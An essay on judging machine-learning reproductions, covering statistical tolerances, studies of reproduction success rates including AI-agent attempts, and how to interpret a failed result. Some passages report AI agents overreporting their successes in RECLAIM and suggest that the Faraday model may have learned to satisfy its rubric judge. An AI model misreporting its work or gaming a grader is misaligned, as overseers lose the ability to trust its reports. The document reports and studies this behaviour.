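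| Equivalent to within half a point | Not shown | The true gap could be as large as 1.3 points |
| Equivalent to within 1.5 points | Match | The true gap is probably between 0.3 and 1.3 points |
| Same ranking | Unknown | The reproducer has to run B as well |

Raff used the 10% rule only "as a last resort". The main requirement was that at least 75% of a paper's claims be confirmed. If a paper compared algorithms, at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to agree with the original. If it claimed a speedup of hundreds of times, a speedup of the same order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speedup could confirm a claim of 700-fold.

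Percentage rules can be too loose. For SharpZO on ImageNet, the 10% rule would accept even B's 83.1% as a reproduction of A's 84.3%. The verdict can also depend on whether the paper reports accuracy or error rate. A reproduced accuracy of 80% passes because it is within 10% of 84.3%. If the same results are given as error rates, the reproduction fails because 20% is 27% higher than 15.7%.

A separate tolerance for each paper can avoid this if it accounts for both the claim and the noise. A tolerance smaller than the noise will reject faithful reproductions. In RECLAIM, 76 of the 400 agent runs carried out the right experiment but missed the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they could not tell how many of these misses came from the agents' mistakes and how many from seeds and hardware. Such misses made up 28% of runs where the agent had to train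 the model and 18% of runs where the authors had released a trained one. Seed noise in training could explain the difference, but so could agent error, since training gives an agent more opportunities to make mistakes.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is an unreliable way to compare two results. When two equally precise 95% intervals just touch, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, so treating any overlap as agreement misses many real differences. Noisy reproductions are also more likely to pass this check, because fewer runs make the intervals wider. Error bars that show standard deviations are even less suitable. On AIME'24, DeepScaleR's 37.0 ± 6.6 overlaps with the starting model's 28.7 ± 4.8, but the difference between the two ten-run means is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

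A significance test has the opposite bias from a fixed tolerance. Almost any gap is "not significant" with three runs, while even a trivial one would be significant with a thousand. An equivalence test deals with this by requiring evidence that the gap is small. The reproducer first chooses the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the true gap. The numbers are equivalent if the whole interval lies within plus or minus that amount. Here the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the gap is real but unimportant to someone who cares only about differences above 1.5 points. Against a single published run, three reproduced runs would give an interval from −1.2 to 2.8 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within even two points.

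The coefficient of variation measures the disagreement between the original and reproduced scores without declaring a match or a failure. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Belz and colleagues use a version corrected for small samples, called CV\*, which *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) applies to as few as two scores. For 84.3% and 83.5%, CV\* is below 1%. There is no standard cut-off, and typical values range from under 10% for enzyme tests to over 300% for some measurements of viruses. The result again depends on whether the paper reports accuracy or errors, since the corresponding error rates of 15.7% and 16.5% give a value about five times as high. CV\* is useful for comparing similar measurements. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), for example, uses it when repeating an experiment in which people judged a program that finds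 translation errors.

Rankings are often closer to what a paper claims, but they are noisy when methods are close. When Roth compared random forests with logistic regression, a new seed changed which one performed better 10.4% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating how often method A beats method B across repeated runs, and calling A better only if the evidence rules out a 50% win rate and is compatible with a win rate of at least 75%. They calculate that detecting such an advantage reliably takes 29 pairs of runs, which is more than many reproducers can run.

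A study can also apply separate criteria to the numbers and to the conclusion. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed the data from 180 published studies. The paper records whether each new effect is within 0.05 or 0.20 standard deviations of the original, and whether the new analysis supports the original conclusion, opposes it or is inconclusive.

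### With three runs and no published spread

A reproducer who can afford only three runs, for a paper that gives no spread, still has a few ways to interpret the gap.

The first problem is that a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8. The authors may be able to supply a better estimate, even if they remember only their best and worst scores. The range of five runs is on average 2.33 standard deviations, so the original range for A, from 83.6% to 84.9%, implies a standard deviation of about 0.56. An unexplained "± 0.6" in a paper is also worth asking about, because if it is the standard error of a ten-run mean, the standard deviation is 1.9.

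Running the baseline, B, also helps. If A and B vary about equally, a pooled estimate of the standard deviation from three runs of each narrows the prediction interval for one new run of A from ± 3.0 points to about ± 1.9. Two more runs of A instead would narrow it slightly further, to ± 1.8, but would not show whether A still beats B. More runs of A help mainly by improving the estimate of the spread. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would stay at about ± 1.2, because the published run has its own noise.

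The three runs should vary everything that could reasonably have varied in the original experiment, including the initialization and the order of the data, except the test set, which should stay the same if the original is available. When comparing methods A and B, the reproducer should also pair the runs, using the same split and, where possible, the same data order for both, so that some of the random variation cancels out.

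Since the paper doesn't explain where its number came from, the reproducer can calculate the gap under each plausible explanation, as in the table of standard errors above, and publish all three scores. The reproducer should also report how large a gap the study could have detected. Here, with three runs of A and one published run, that is about 3 points, more than twice A's claimed lead of 1.2 points over B.

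## How often reproductions succeed

Studies of reproduction attempts have found success rates from 8% to 86%. The studies differ in which papers they included, what they counted as a success and who attempted the reproductions. People made the attempts in the older studies, but AI agents made them in the large studies of 2026.

### 255 papers and one reimplementer

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Edward Raff reports successfully reimplementing 162 of 255 papers, or 63.5%. The papers date from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new method. Raff usually counted an attempt as successful if he confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims.

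Raff's choice of papers probably raised the success rate. He made most of the attempts for a software library he was writing, and he began with widely used algorithms that other people had already reproduced. He also dropped any paper whose released code he had looked at before succeeding. People tend to look at the code when they are stuck, so this rule may well have removed papers that would otherwise have counted as failures.

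Raff emailed the authors of 50 papers, and his success rate depended heavily on whether they answered:

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed, and they replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Emailed, but no reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| No contact | 205 | 139 (68%) |

The difference between 85% and 4% is far too large to be due to chance, but the replies may not have caused it. Well-organised authors may be more likely to reply. Raff also suggests that a reply may have made him more motivated to continue, and an unanswered email is a natural point to give up. The papers he emailed about also seem to have been harder than the rest, since he reproduced only 46% of them. A reply may help a lot when someone is stuck, but these figures can't show how much.

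Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper or attempt and tested which ones were associated with success. He reproduced 72% of the papers that specified their hyperparameters and 38% of those that did not. He reproduced 83% of the mainly empirical papers, but only 37% of the mainly theoretical ones. The strongest predictor was how many times he had to read a paper before his program seemed complete. He reproduced all 45 papers that took one reading, but only 14 of the 75 that took six or more. The number of readings is partly a result of difficulty, however, because a reproducer who is struggling goes back to the paper.

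Raff reproduced 27 of 28 deep-learning papers and none of the six on Bayesian methods. The year of publication made no detectable difference to whether he succeeded. He made every attempt himself, so some of these patterns may reflect his own strengths, and he warns against generalising from the results by topic.

### Papers that share code and data

Raff deliberately ignored the authors' code, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* used whatever the authors had released to try to reproduce 22 highly cited papers. It fully or partly reproduced six of the seven that shared code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%).

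With so few papers, both rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 49% to 97% with code and from 15% to 58% without it. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Highly cited papers are also more likely to describe methods that other people have already got working.

The team found that reproductions failed more often when the data was poorly documented. They found no such link for poorly documented code, as long as it had been shared, but this is weak evidence because only seven of the papers shared any code.

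Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, applied these two success rates to a much larger set of papers. They used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, published between 2014 and 2024, and to record whether each one shared its code and used open data. They then estimated the share of empirical papers that could be reproduced in each year:

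R = 0.33 × d + 0.86 × c

Here d is the share of papers with open data but no code, and c is the share with both.

| Year | Open data only (d) | Open data and code (c) | No open data | Estimate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 57% | 11% | 32% | 28% |
| 2024 | 27% | 64% | 9% | 64% |

(In 2024, R and c are equal only by coincidence.)

Nobody tried to reproduce these papers. The estimate assumes two fixed success rates and rises because more authors share code and data. Coakley and colleagues present it as an approximation, and there are several reasons to treat it as rough.

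They write that their method leaves out papers without open data, but the formula in effect counts those papers as failures. Removing them from the total as well would give 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a much smaller rise. The 0.86 is based on seven papers, and putting the ends of the two confidence intervals into the formula gives a range of 35% to 78% for 2024. A paper can also count as sharing code even if the code is incomplete, which the audit by Iversen and colleagues suggests is common.

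The rise in code sharing, from 13% of empirical papers to 69%, is much better established than the estimate based on it. The rise began before the conferences introduced their reproducibility checklists. It is consistent with Raff's finding that the year of publication made no difference, because he did not use the authors' code.

### Thousands of agent-run attempts at ICML papers

The largest count comes from the 2026 ICML challenge. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants and their coding agents published 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. Abid gives these results, which overlap:

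| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants chose their own papers, and several people could attempt the same one. There were about three logbooks per paper. Each further attempt is another chance to verify or falsify a claim, so both percentages would probably rise if more people took part.

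A few participants also did a large share of the work. In a reply to ProCreations, who came second, a user who analysed the leaderboard counted 363 logbooks by the winner and 352 by ProCreations. That is about 19 a day each, so neither can have checked the agents' work very closely.

The same user found 405 claims that the challenge's automated judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for values of a quantity α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations found that it failed at 2/3. Another participant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because it assessed each one on the evidence it contained. A "verified" claim therefore has supporting evidence that the judge accepted, but a harder test might still refute it.

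A "falsified" claim may be a minor one. ProCreations' *Falsification logbook* marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false, using only a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. One claim is that performance drops by 45% as problems become more complex, but ProCreations calculates 35%. If that is right, the authors should correct the figure, but a large drop remains. Under Hugging Face's rules, a falsification of this kind could earn as many points as one that took days of computing.

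Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification and found that some were mistaken and others were real. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness, and the code for another trained the model on a different loss from the one in the theory. When the organisers contacted authors, some confirmed the problems and began corrections. Many of the remaining claims stayed inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too small.

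SAI, a team co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, applied a stricter standard to papers from the same conference. It started with all 168 papers that ICML had selected for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. Its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims. According to the Chinese press article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (Huxiu, 2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the claims for 34 of those papers, and more than 80% for only eight. Common obstacles included code that would not run, incomplete instructions and public models that had gone offline. In such cases SAI's system could not get the experiment working, but a persistent person might have.

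### RECLAIM's 100 papers

The ICML participants chose their own papers and tests, whereas RECLAIM has a fixed target for each of its 100 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI agents one attempt at each target. The agents could use the paper, whatever its authors had released, and a GPU time allowance based on the experiment's estimated cost.

| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of the four agents |
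|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 12% | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

Across all four agents, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, chance could easily explain the drop from 41% to 27% but would not easily explain the drop to 12%.

Salunkhe and colleagues did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini model, because of the cost, so these rates do not show what the strongest agents can do. Those agents may do better, since recent models have come close to the maximum score on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents rerun released code that is known to work. RECLAIM is harder, even when the authors released everything, because nobody has checked beforehand that the code gives the published number.

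Most of the failed attempts ended early, using on average 29% of their GPU time. The most common mistake, which accounts for 63 attempts, was that the agent wrote its own implementation of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually checked the new component against a published number before using much compute on it. A person could do the same with little extra work.

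Some agents overreported their successes and others underreported them. In total, they reported 128 successes, compared with the 73 confirmed. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 but had 27. Anyone who uses an agent for a reproduction therefore needs to check the logs and outputs as well as its final summary.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded RECLAIM's runs by reading the logs and sometimes recalculating results from saved files. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts on whether a result had been reproduced matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some verdicts are probably wrong, but a few errors can't explain how much the success rate fell without released code.

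### Partial credit on PaperBench and Replica

Many of the RECLAIM agents partly reproduced a paper's results. The two strongest agents reached at least a partial result on about two-thirds of the papers when they had code and data but had to train the model. RECLAIM's success rate doesn't count partial results, but other benchmarks give credit for them.

PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the authors' code. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed rubric that the original authors helped write. Attempts can earn partial credit, so a PaperBench score is not a success rate. An agent that correctly programs most of a method but never gets the published number could score well on PaperBench and would fail on RECLAIM.

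Replica, a set of tasks from Falck and colleagues, also uses rubrics, but software writes them. The team trained an agent called Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that can call on other coding agents. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks held back from training.

This is good evidence that training can make a fairly small model better at replication. But the rubric-based judge also provided the reward during training, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce work that the judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues report that the judge's scores agree with people's assessments, which makes this less of a worry. Faraday scored higher than two other models, but that comparison doesn't measure what share of papers it could reproduce.

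The success rate also depends on the type of claim. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), agents work from the paper alone to reproduce claims such as an error of less than 5%. An error of 1% or 4.9% would meet that threshold, but neither would meet a target of 4.2% with a narrow tolerance.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

An 86% success rate in one study and 41% in another do not show that the first set of papers was more reliable or that its reproducers were more skilled. Suppose that a paper makes five claims, and that each has an independent 60% chance of passing when someone tests it. The success rate then depends almost entirely on the standard:

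| Standard for success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At least one claim passes | 99% |
| At least four of the five pass | 34% |
| All five pass | 8% |

The two success rates from ICML 2026 also use different standards. In the challenge, 51% of papers had at least one verified claim, while SAI confirmed more than 80% of the claims in 8% of the papers it completed. SAI's rate rises to 32% when the threshold is lowered to 40% of claims.

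The studies also left out different papers:

| Study | Papers left out | Standard for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff's reimplementations | Any whose code he saw before succeeding | Usually 75% of claims | 63.5% |
| Highly cited papers | Any that needed more hardware than the team had | Full or partial reproduction | 86% with code, 33% without |
| ICML challenge | Any that no participant picked | At least one verified claim | 51% |
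| SAI | 63 of 168 that it did not complete | More than 80% of claims | 8% |
| RECLAIM | Any that needed over 96 H100-hours or a paid service | One target result | 41%, 27% or 15% |

If SAI had counted the 63 incomplete papers as failures, its success rate would have been 5%. Most of the replication reports in ReScience C described successes, but abandoned attempts are missing because someone had to finish and publish each report.

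Effort varied too. Raff could return to a paper over several years, the team reproducing highly cited papers had a 40-hour limit, and a RECLAIM agent had a single attempt. Raff suggests using survival analysis, which measures how long something takes to happen. A study would then report how many papers had been reproduced after a day, a week or a year, and count unfinished reproductions as "not yet" rather than as failures.

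### Missing code, missing data and too little compute

Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same reproducers applied the same standard to every paper. These comparisons most clearly link failure to missing code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash on RECLAIM and the people who tried to reproduce the highly cited papers both did much better when the authors had released their code.

Released code seems to help mainly because people and agents can run it. In 58 of RECLAIM's 73 successes, the agent ran the authors' own main program. Authors who release code might also do more careful work, which would make their papers easier to reproduce even without the code. That may explain a little of the advantage. Raff, who didn't use released code, reproduced 68% of the papers whose authors had released theirs and 59% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

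Having the code is often not enough to reproduce a result. Every agent in RECLAIM failed on most of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. Sometimes the agent tested the wrong file when there were several released files. For seven papers, a setting in a released configuration file or model description differed from the one in the paper, so an agent that used the released setting could run a different experiment.

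It is harder to tell how often missing data causes failure, because most of these studies excluded papers whose data they could not get. Raff reproduced 65% of the papers that used at least one public dataset and 59% of those that used none, a difference that could again be due to chance. Missing data probably prevents more attempts than it causes to fail. Once an attempt is under way, a poor description of the data may be a bigger problem than missing data, as it seems to have been for the highly cited papers.

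In two studies, papers that needed a lot of compute were rarely reproduced, even when the compute was available. Raff had access to a computing cluster but failed to reproduce any of the ten papers that needed one. In RECLAIM, agents succeeded in one of 48 attempts at the 12 papers with the largest allowance, 96 H100-hours. They used only 6% of the time available, so more compute would not have helped. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that expensive experiments are also more complicated, since they more often involve training a model from scratch. Raff thought that papers might leave out important details of how a cluster was organised.

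Cost matters more in deciding how much of a paper to test. RECLAIM's median target needs about $8 of GPU time, whereas Huxiu reports that SAI's median cost to reproduce a whole paper is about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. The papers and methods differ, but most of the thousandfold gap probably comes from testing every claim instead of one.

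## What a gap shows about the original claim

Success rates describe whole collections of papers, but a reproducer usually has one paper and one gap to explain. Suppose ten runs of method A average 82.1%, but the bird paper reports 84.3%. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the two experiments must differ somehow. The paper may be wrong, or the reproducer may have used the wrong learning rate.

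### Why a failure does not identify its cause

A claim predicts a particular number only with the help of many other assumptions: that the reproducer has the same photographs and the same split, that the new program has no bugs, that the settings are right, and that training ran for long enough. If H is the claim and X₁ to Xₙ are these assumptions, the experiment tests them all together:

(H and X₁ and X₂ and … and Xₙ) → the published result

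A different result means that the original claim or at least one assumption behind the reproduction is false, but it doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in physics experiments in 1906, and philosophers now call it Duhem's problem.

Some of the assumptions concern the reproducer's own skill. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a 2020 article for the online magazine The Gradient, Raff discusses the 255 papers he tried to reimplement. He failed with every Bayesian paper and every paper on fairness, but he doesn't believe those fields are irreproducible. He thinks people who know them better might succeed, so he treats his overall success rate as a lower bound.

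Machine learning has one advantage over physics here because most of the assumptions are about files and programs, which a reproducer can often check one at a time.

### Control experiments

A control experiment tests part of the setup on something with a known answer. The most useful control is usually reproducing the baseline's published score. If B reaches its published 83.1%, the data, the split and the scoring are probably right, since A and B share them. If B also comes out two points low, the fault probably lies in something they share, and A's low score is very weak evidence about A. The partial replication that ran out of memory had this problem with its large network.

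If the authors released a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of their trained model, the reproducer can find out whether the gap comes from training or from scoring. The table shows what each explanation predicts, with invented numbers:

| Model trained by | Scored with | If only training differs | If only scoring differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Authors' code | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Authors | Reproducer's code | 84.3% | 82.1% |
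| Reproducer | Authors' code | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| Reproducer | Reproducer's code | 82.1% | 82.1% |

Only the tests in the two middle rows distinguish the explanations, and many reproducers run neither. Scoring the authors' model takes minutes because it needs no training. But if that checkpoint scores 84.3%, this confirms only that a model with that score exists, and the recipe in the paper might still not produce it.

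If the original training code runs and reproduces the published number, the reproducer can replace its parts with their own one at a time, starting with the data loading, then the network, then the learning-rate schedule. The accuracy should drop when the faulty part goes in. If there are eight differences and only one causes the gap, testing half of the remaining differences at a time finds it in three tests instead of up to seven.

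Testing in the other direction as well helps confirm the result. If the learning-rate schedule seems responsible, putting the original schedule into the reproducer's program should bring the accuracy back up. If this recovers only half of the gap, there is another cause. Some causes have an effect only in combination. A small batch and a high learning rate may each be harmless alone but harmful together, in which case changing one element at a time would miss them.

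These checks rule out other explanations for the gap until an error in the original claim is the most likely one left, but they can't prove the claim false. Sometimes they reveal the fault, as in the Chinchilla case, where the original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early.

### Number, ranking, explanation and generality

Even a gap with a known cause may not affect the claim a reader cares about. A typical paper makes at least four claims, any of which can be wrong while the others hold: that a method achieves the printed number, that the methods rank in a certain order, that the better method wins for the reason given, and that the results generalize to some degree beyond the experiments.

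| What the reproducer finds | What it threatens | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both score two points low, and A still leads by 1.2 | The number | The ranking |
| A scores 84.3%, but B does too after equal tuning | The ranking, and with it the explanation | The number |
| A beats B, but still does so without the component that supposedly helps | The explanation | The number and the ranking |
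| A beats B on the original photographs but not on birds from another continent | The generality | The number and the ranking on the original data |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe real disputes of each kind in *Position*, a paper calling for conferences to publish refutations. Some of them wrote several of the critiques they cite, so the descriptions are partly one side's account.

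A wrong number may or may not affect the conclusions. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* included a formula for how much a language model's output distribution changes when it writes n answers and keeps the best. Other teams used the formula to study what happens when a model's outputs are optimized too strongly for a reward model's score. The formula turned out to be a loose upper bound, not an equality. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether correcting it changes the later results. In the Chinchilla case, somebody did check, and the corrected constants agreed better with the paper's advice than the original ones.

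*Privacy for Free*, which won an outstanding-paper award at ICML 2022, claimed that training on a small synthetic summary of a dataset gives models that are accurate and protect the privacy of the people in the data. Carlini and colleagues replied that, according to statistical tests, the method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that a widely used older method did better. A perfect rerun of the original experiments would not have settled how the method ranked, because the dispute was about what to compare it with.

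A paper's explanation can be wrong even when all its measurements are correct. A paper in Nature and two at NeurIPS reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop activity patterns like those in the brains of mammals, and that the patterns emerge naturally from the task. Schaeffer and others later argued that the patterns came from the researchers' design choices rather than the task. Testing such an explanation requires keeping the task, changing the design choices, and checking whether the patterns still appear, because repeating the original setup will just produce them again.

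The debate over model collapse was about generality. Several papers, including one in Nature, warned that generative models would degrade quickly as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. In those experiments, each model trained only on the output of the one before it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's output. When members of the same team and their co-authors trained models on a mixture of real and synthetic data, the models degraded little or not at all. The prediction about future models can be wrong even if the original experiments are correct under their own assumption.

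Some claims can't be tested by reproduction. Francesco Orabona objected that the main contribution of another award-winning paper, on an optimizer that sets its own learning rate, had already existed for eight years, and better measurements can't answer that objection. Carlini complained that InstaHide, a scheme for hiding private images, never defined "private", so no attack could count as breaking it. A reproducer who finds that a claim is undefined should say so instead of inventing a definition and testing that.

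### How much one failure should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a failure should lower one's confidence. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before the reproduction, the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Suppose also that a false claim fails to reproduce 90% of the time. The remaining quantity is how often a true claim fails, which depends on how good the reproduction is. Call it f. After one failure, the probability that the claim is true is

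0.8 × f / (0.8 × f + 0.2 × 0.9)

| Kind of reproduction | How often a true claim fails (f) | Probability that the claim is true after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rough: guessed settings, reduced scale | 40% | 0.64 |
| Faithful: same data, confirmed settings | 10% | 0.31 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 80 make true claims and 20 make false ones. Rough reproductions fail for 32 of the true claims and 18 of the false ones, so 32 of the 50 failures (64%) involve a true claim. Faithful reproductions fail for only 8 of the true claims and the same 18 false ones, so 8 of the 26 failures (31%) involve a true claim.

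If a rough reproduction fails, the claim is still more likely true than false. If a faithful reproduction fails, the claim is probably false, but a one-in-three chance of being true is too high to consider the question settled.

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the reproduction. Someone who gave the claim only a 50% chance beforehand would lower that to 31% after a rough attempt failed, or to 10% after a faithful one failed. Two sensible people can therefore read the same report and reach different conclusions, which is a good reason for reproducers to publish their results along with their verdict.

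More failed reproductions strengthen the evidence against a claim only if they are independent. A second failed rough reproduction, by a team that made its own guesses, would lower the probability that the original claim is true from 0.64 to 0.44. Two such failures are still weaker evidence than one failed faithful reproduction. If the second team copied the first team's guess about a missing setting, its failure would add almost no evidence.

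The same arithmetic shows how useful a control experiment is. Suppose that three quarters of the rough failures of true claims come from faults in the shared setup, such as a wrong split, and that these faults always spoil the baseline as well. Such faults would then affect 30% of all attempts. The baseline would be spoiled for 24 of the 32 true claims that failed and about 5.4 of the 18 false claims that failed, leaving 8 true claims and about 12.6 false ones that failed with a correct baseline.

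| Result for the baseline | Probability that the claim is true after a rough failure |
|---|---|
| Not checked | 0.64 |
| Matches its published number | 0.39 |
| Misses its published number too | 0.82 |

A failed rough reproduction is nearly as informative as a failed faithful one if the baseline is correct, but if the baseline is wrong, the failure should barely change the estimated probability that the original claim is true. One extra run of the older baseline method can therefore be more useful than several extra runs of the new method.

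Nobody knows these probabilities for a real paper. The calculation is still useful because it makes the reproducer consider how often their own procedure would fail on a true claim. Trying the procedure on a few well-established results would give a rough estimate of that failure rate.

### Why a match is limited evidence too

With the same invented numbers, a match from a faithful reimplementation raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to 0.97. That figure depends on the assumption that a false claim would match only 10% of the time, which is usually wrong for a rerun.

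A rerun repeats any bugs in the authors' code, so it may match the published result almost as often when the claim is false as when it is true. If a rerun matches 95% of the time for true claims and 90% of the time for false ones, a match raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to only 0.81. The rerun is still worth doing because it confirms that the files work and gives a starting point for control experiments. Raff avoided the authors' code partly because a bug may happen to improve the results. In the Gradient article, he adds that if nobody can get the result without the authors' code, the paper may have left out what made the method work.

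Leaked test data has the same effect, and can persist in a reimplementation as well. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 test photographs also appear in the training set, and method A has memorised all of them. A's score of 84.3% is 4,215 correct answers. Without the 250 duplicates, it gets 3,965 out of 4,750, or 83.5%. If B doesn't memorise, and scores 83.1% with or without the duplicates, A's lead shrinks from 1.2 points to about 0.4. Anyone who downloads the same dataset will still find a lead of 1.2 points, even with their own code. Removing the test photographs that also occur in the training data and scoring both methods again corrects the comparison. A simple comparison of files will find exact copies, but cropped or resized ones need a search for similar images.

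A weak baseline, as in the min-p dispute, is a third way to get a match for the wrong reason. If the original settings for B were poor, a reproducer who reuses them will find the same lead for A.

A match is stronger evidence when the reproduction could easily have failed to match. If the reproducer writes a new program before looking at the authors' code and runs it on the original data, a bug in either program could prevent a match. A match on new data also rules out leaks between the original training and test sets. But if the reproducer chose the value of an ambiguous setting because it gave the result closest to the published number, as happened with FACTER's threshold, that choice partly produced the match.

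### Two teams and one interpretability paper

Two studies accepted by the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2026 reproduce *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main claim is about explanation, so it is harder to test than a claim about accuracy.

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a standard part of most neural networks. It takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each one through a nonlinear function, which makes it hard to tell from the weights alone what the MLP computes. A bilinear MLP leaves that function out. It calculates two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them together in pairs:

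g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here x is the input, W and V are tables of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Any output of the layer is a sum of products of two inputs. This sum can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric table of numbers. Standard algebra splits Q into separate input patterns, called eigenvectors, each with a number that gives how strongly it raises or lowers the output. For a network that classifies images, a researcher can display these patterns as pictures and see what the layer responds to without running the network on any data.

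Pearce and colleagues claim that such layers perform competitively with ordinary ones, and that their weights have a simple structure that people can interpret, in both image classifiers and language models. No reproduction could refute the algebra, which is certain, but the claims about performance and simplicity are empirical. A reproducer might keep only the ten strongest patterns for each output and measure how much accuracy the network loses. A small loss would support the claim of simple structure, but two careful teams could still disagree about whether the pictures explain anything, because that is partly a matter of judgement.

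According to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, Itay Erlich, May Ben Zion and Jacob Shashoua wrote one of the studies, and Hamid Reza Ahmadi, Mihnea Andrei Bârsan, Jan Jelínek and Robert-Ștefan Sofroni wrote the other. The teams share no members, so they are more independent than the two that reproduced FACTER. They are not fully independent, because the original authors shared their code and trained models. If both teams analysed the same released model, their agreement would confirm the analysis of that model but would not show that a newly trained model has the same structure.

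Two reproduction studies can disagree without either being wrong. If one team tested image classifiers and the other language models, different answers would bear on how widely the claim holds. If one team reran the released code and the other wrote its own, a difference would suggest a mismatch between the paper and the code. Before comparing the verdicts on each claim, a reader therefore needs to know which model, data and code each team used.

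Erlich, Ben Zion and Shashoua's study won an Outstanding Paper Award, as did the critique of min-p. The award recognises the quality of the reproduction, whether or not the original claim held up.

### How strongly to speak

Researchers disagree about how publicly and how bluntly to report that a paper seems wrong. Raff is one of the more cautious. He writes in The Gradient that nobody should take his results as a definitive statement of what is reproducible, and he thinks machine learning does better than most disciplines.

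Schaeffer and colleagues think the field says too little about its errors, and they want the main conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. The track would also take critiques of papers whose results reproduce but whose narrative is misleading. Conferences, unlike journals, generally have no editors who can attach a correction or force a retraction, so a flawed paper keeps its standing after others have found the flaw. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline. He documented the finding only on Twitter and said that the field would not value a publication about it. In another, a critique in the journal Distill has received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

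Refutations can also do harm. Unvetted accusations can damage the reputation of people whose work is sound, and on social media the side with more followers may win. A refutation can also be wrong. One team reported that *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence meant to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers, was not robust. The team then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. The organisers of the ICML 2026 challenge also found that some of its falsifications were mistaken.

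With the invented numbers above, someone who publicly declared a claim false after every failed rough reproduction would be wrong 64% of the time. With faithful reproductions, they would still be wrong about 30% of the time.

To guard against this, Schaeffer and colleagues would have reviewers check that the original authors know about the objections and have had a chance to respond, and would include those authors in the review. Submissions would have to address something substantive, such as a central claim, core method or basic assumption, and be about the research, not the people who did it. Schaeffer and colleagues don't always follow that last rule in their own paper. They write that an unnamed ICLR 2025 submission "intentionally suppressed" contrary evidence, though they grant that their anecdotes probably have another side. Even when an experiment shows that a result is wrong, it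 can't show what the authors intended.

Part of the proposal has since been realised. The 2026 NeurIPS reproducibility track invites work on the reproducibility, replicability and generalisability of published claims. This scope covers three of the four kinds of gap above fairly well, but covers misleading explanations less clearly. The min-p critique, which Schaeffer and colleagues had offered as an example of what their proposed track would publish, was accepted. But the track's papers are not included in the NeurIPS proceedings, so a critique still has slightly less standing than the paper it criticises.

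The two sides are mostly discussing different evidence. Raff counts failures without tracing each one to a particular fault. Most of the refutations that Schaeffer and colleagues admire identify a specific fault, such as an untuned baseline or an unrealistic assumption. Blunt language is appropriate when the fault is known, especially if fixing it changes the result. When the fault is unknown, it seems right to be cautious but still report the failure, because the next person to try will want to know what has already failed.

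### Choosing a verdict

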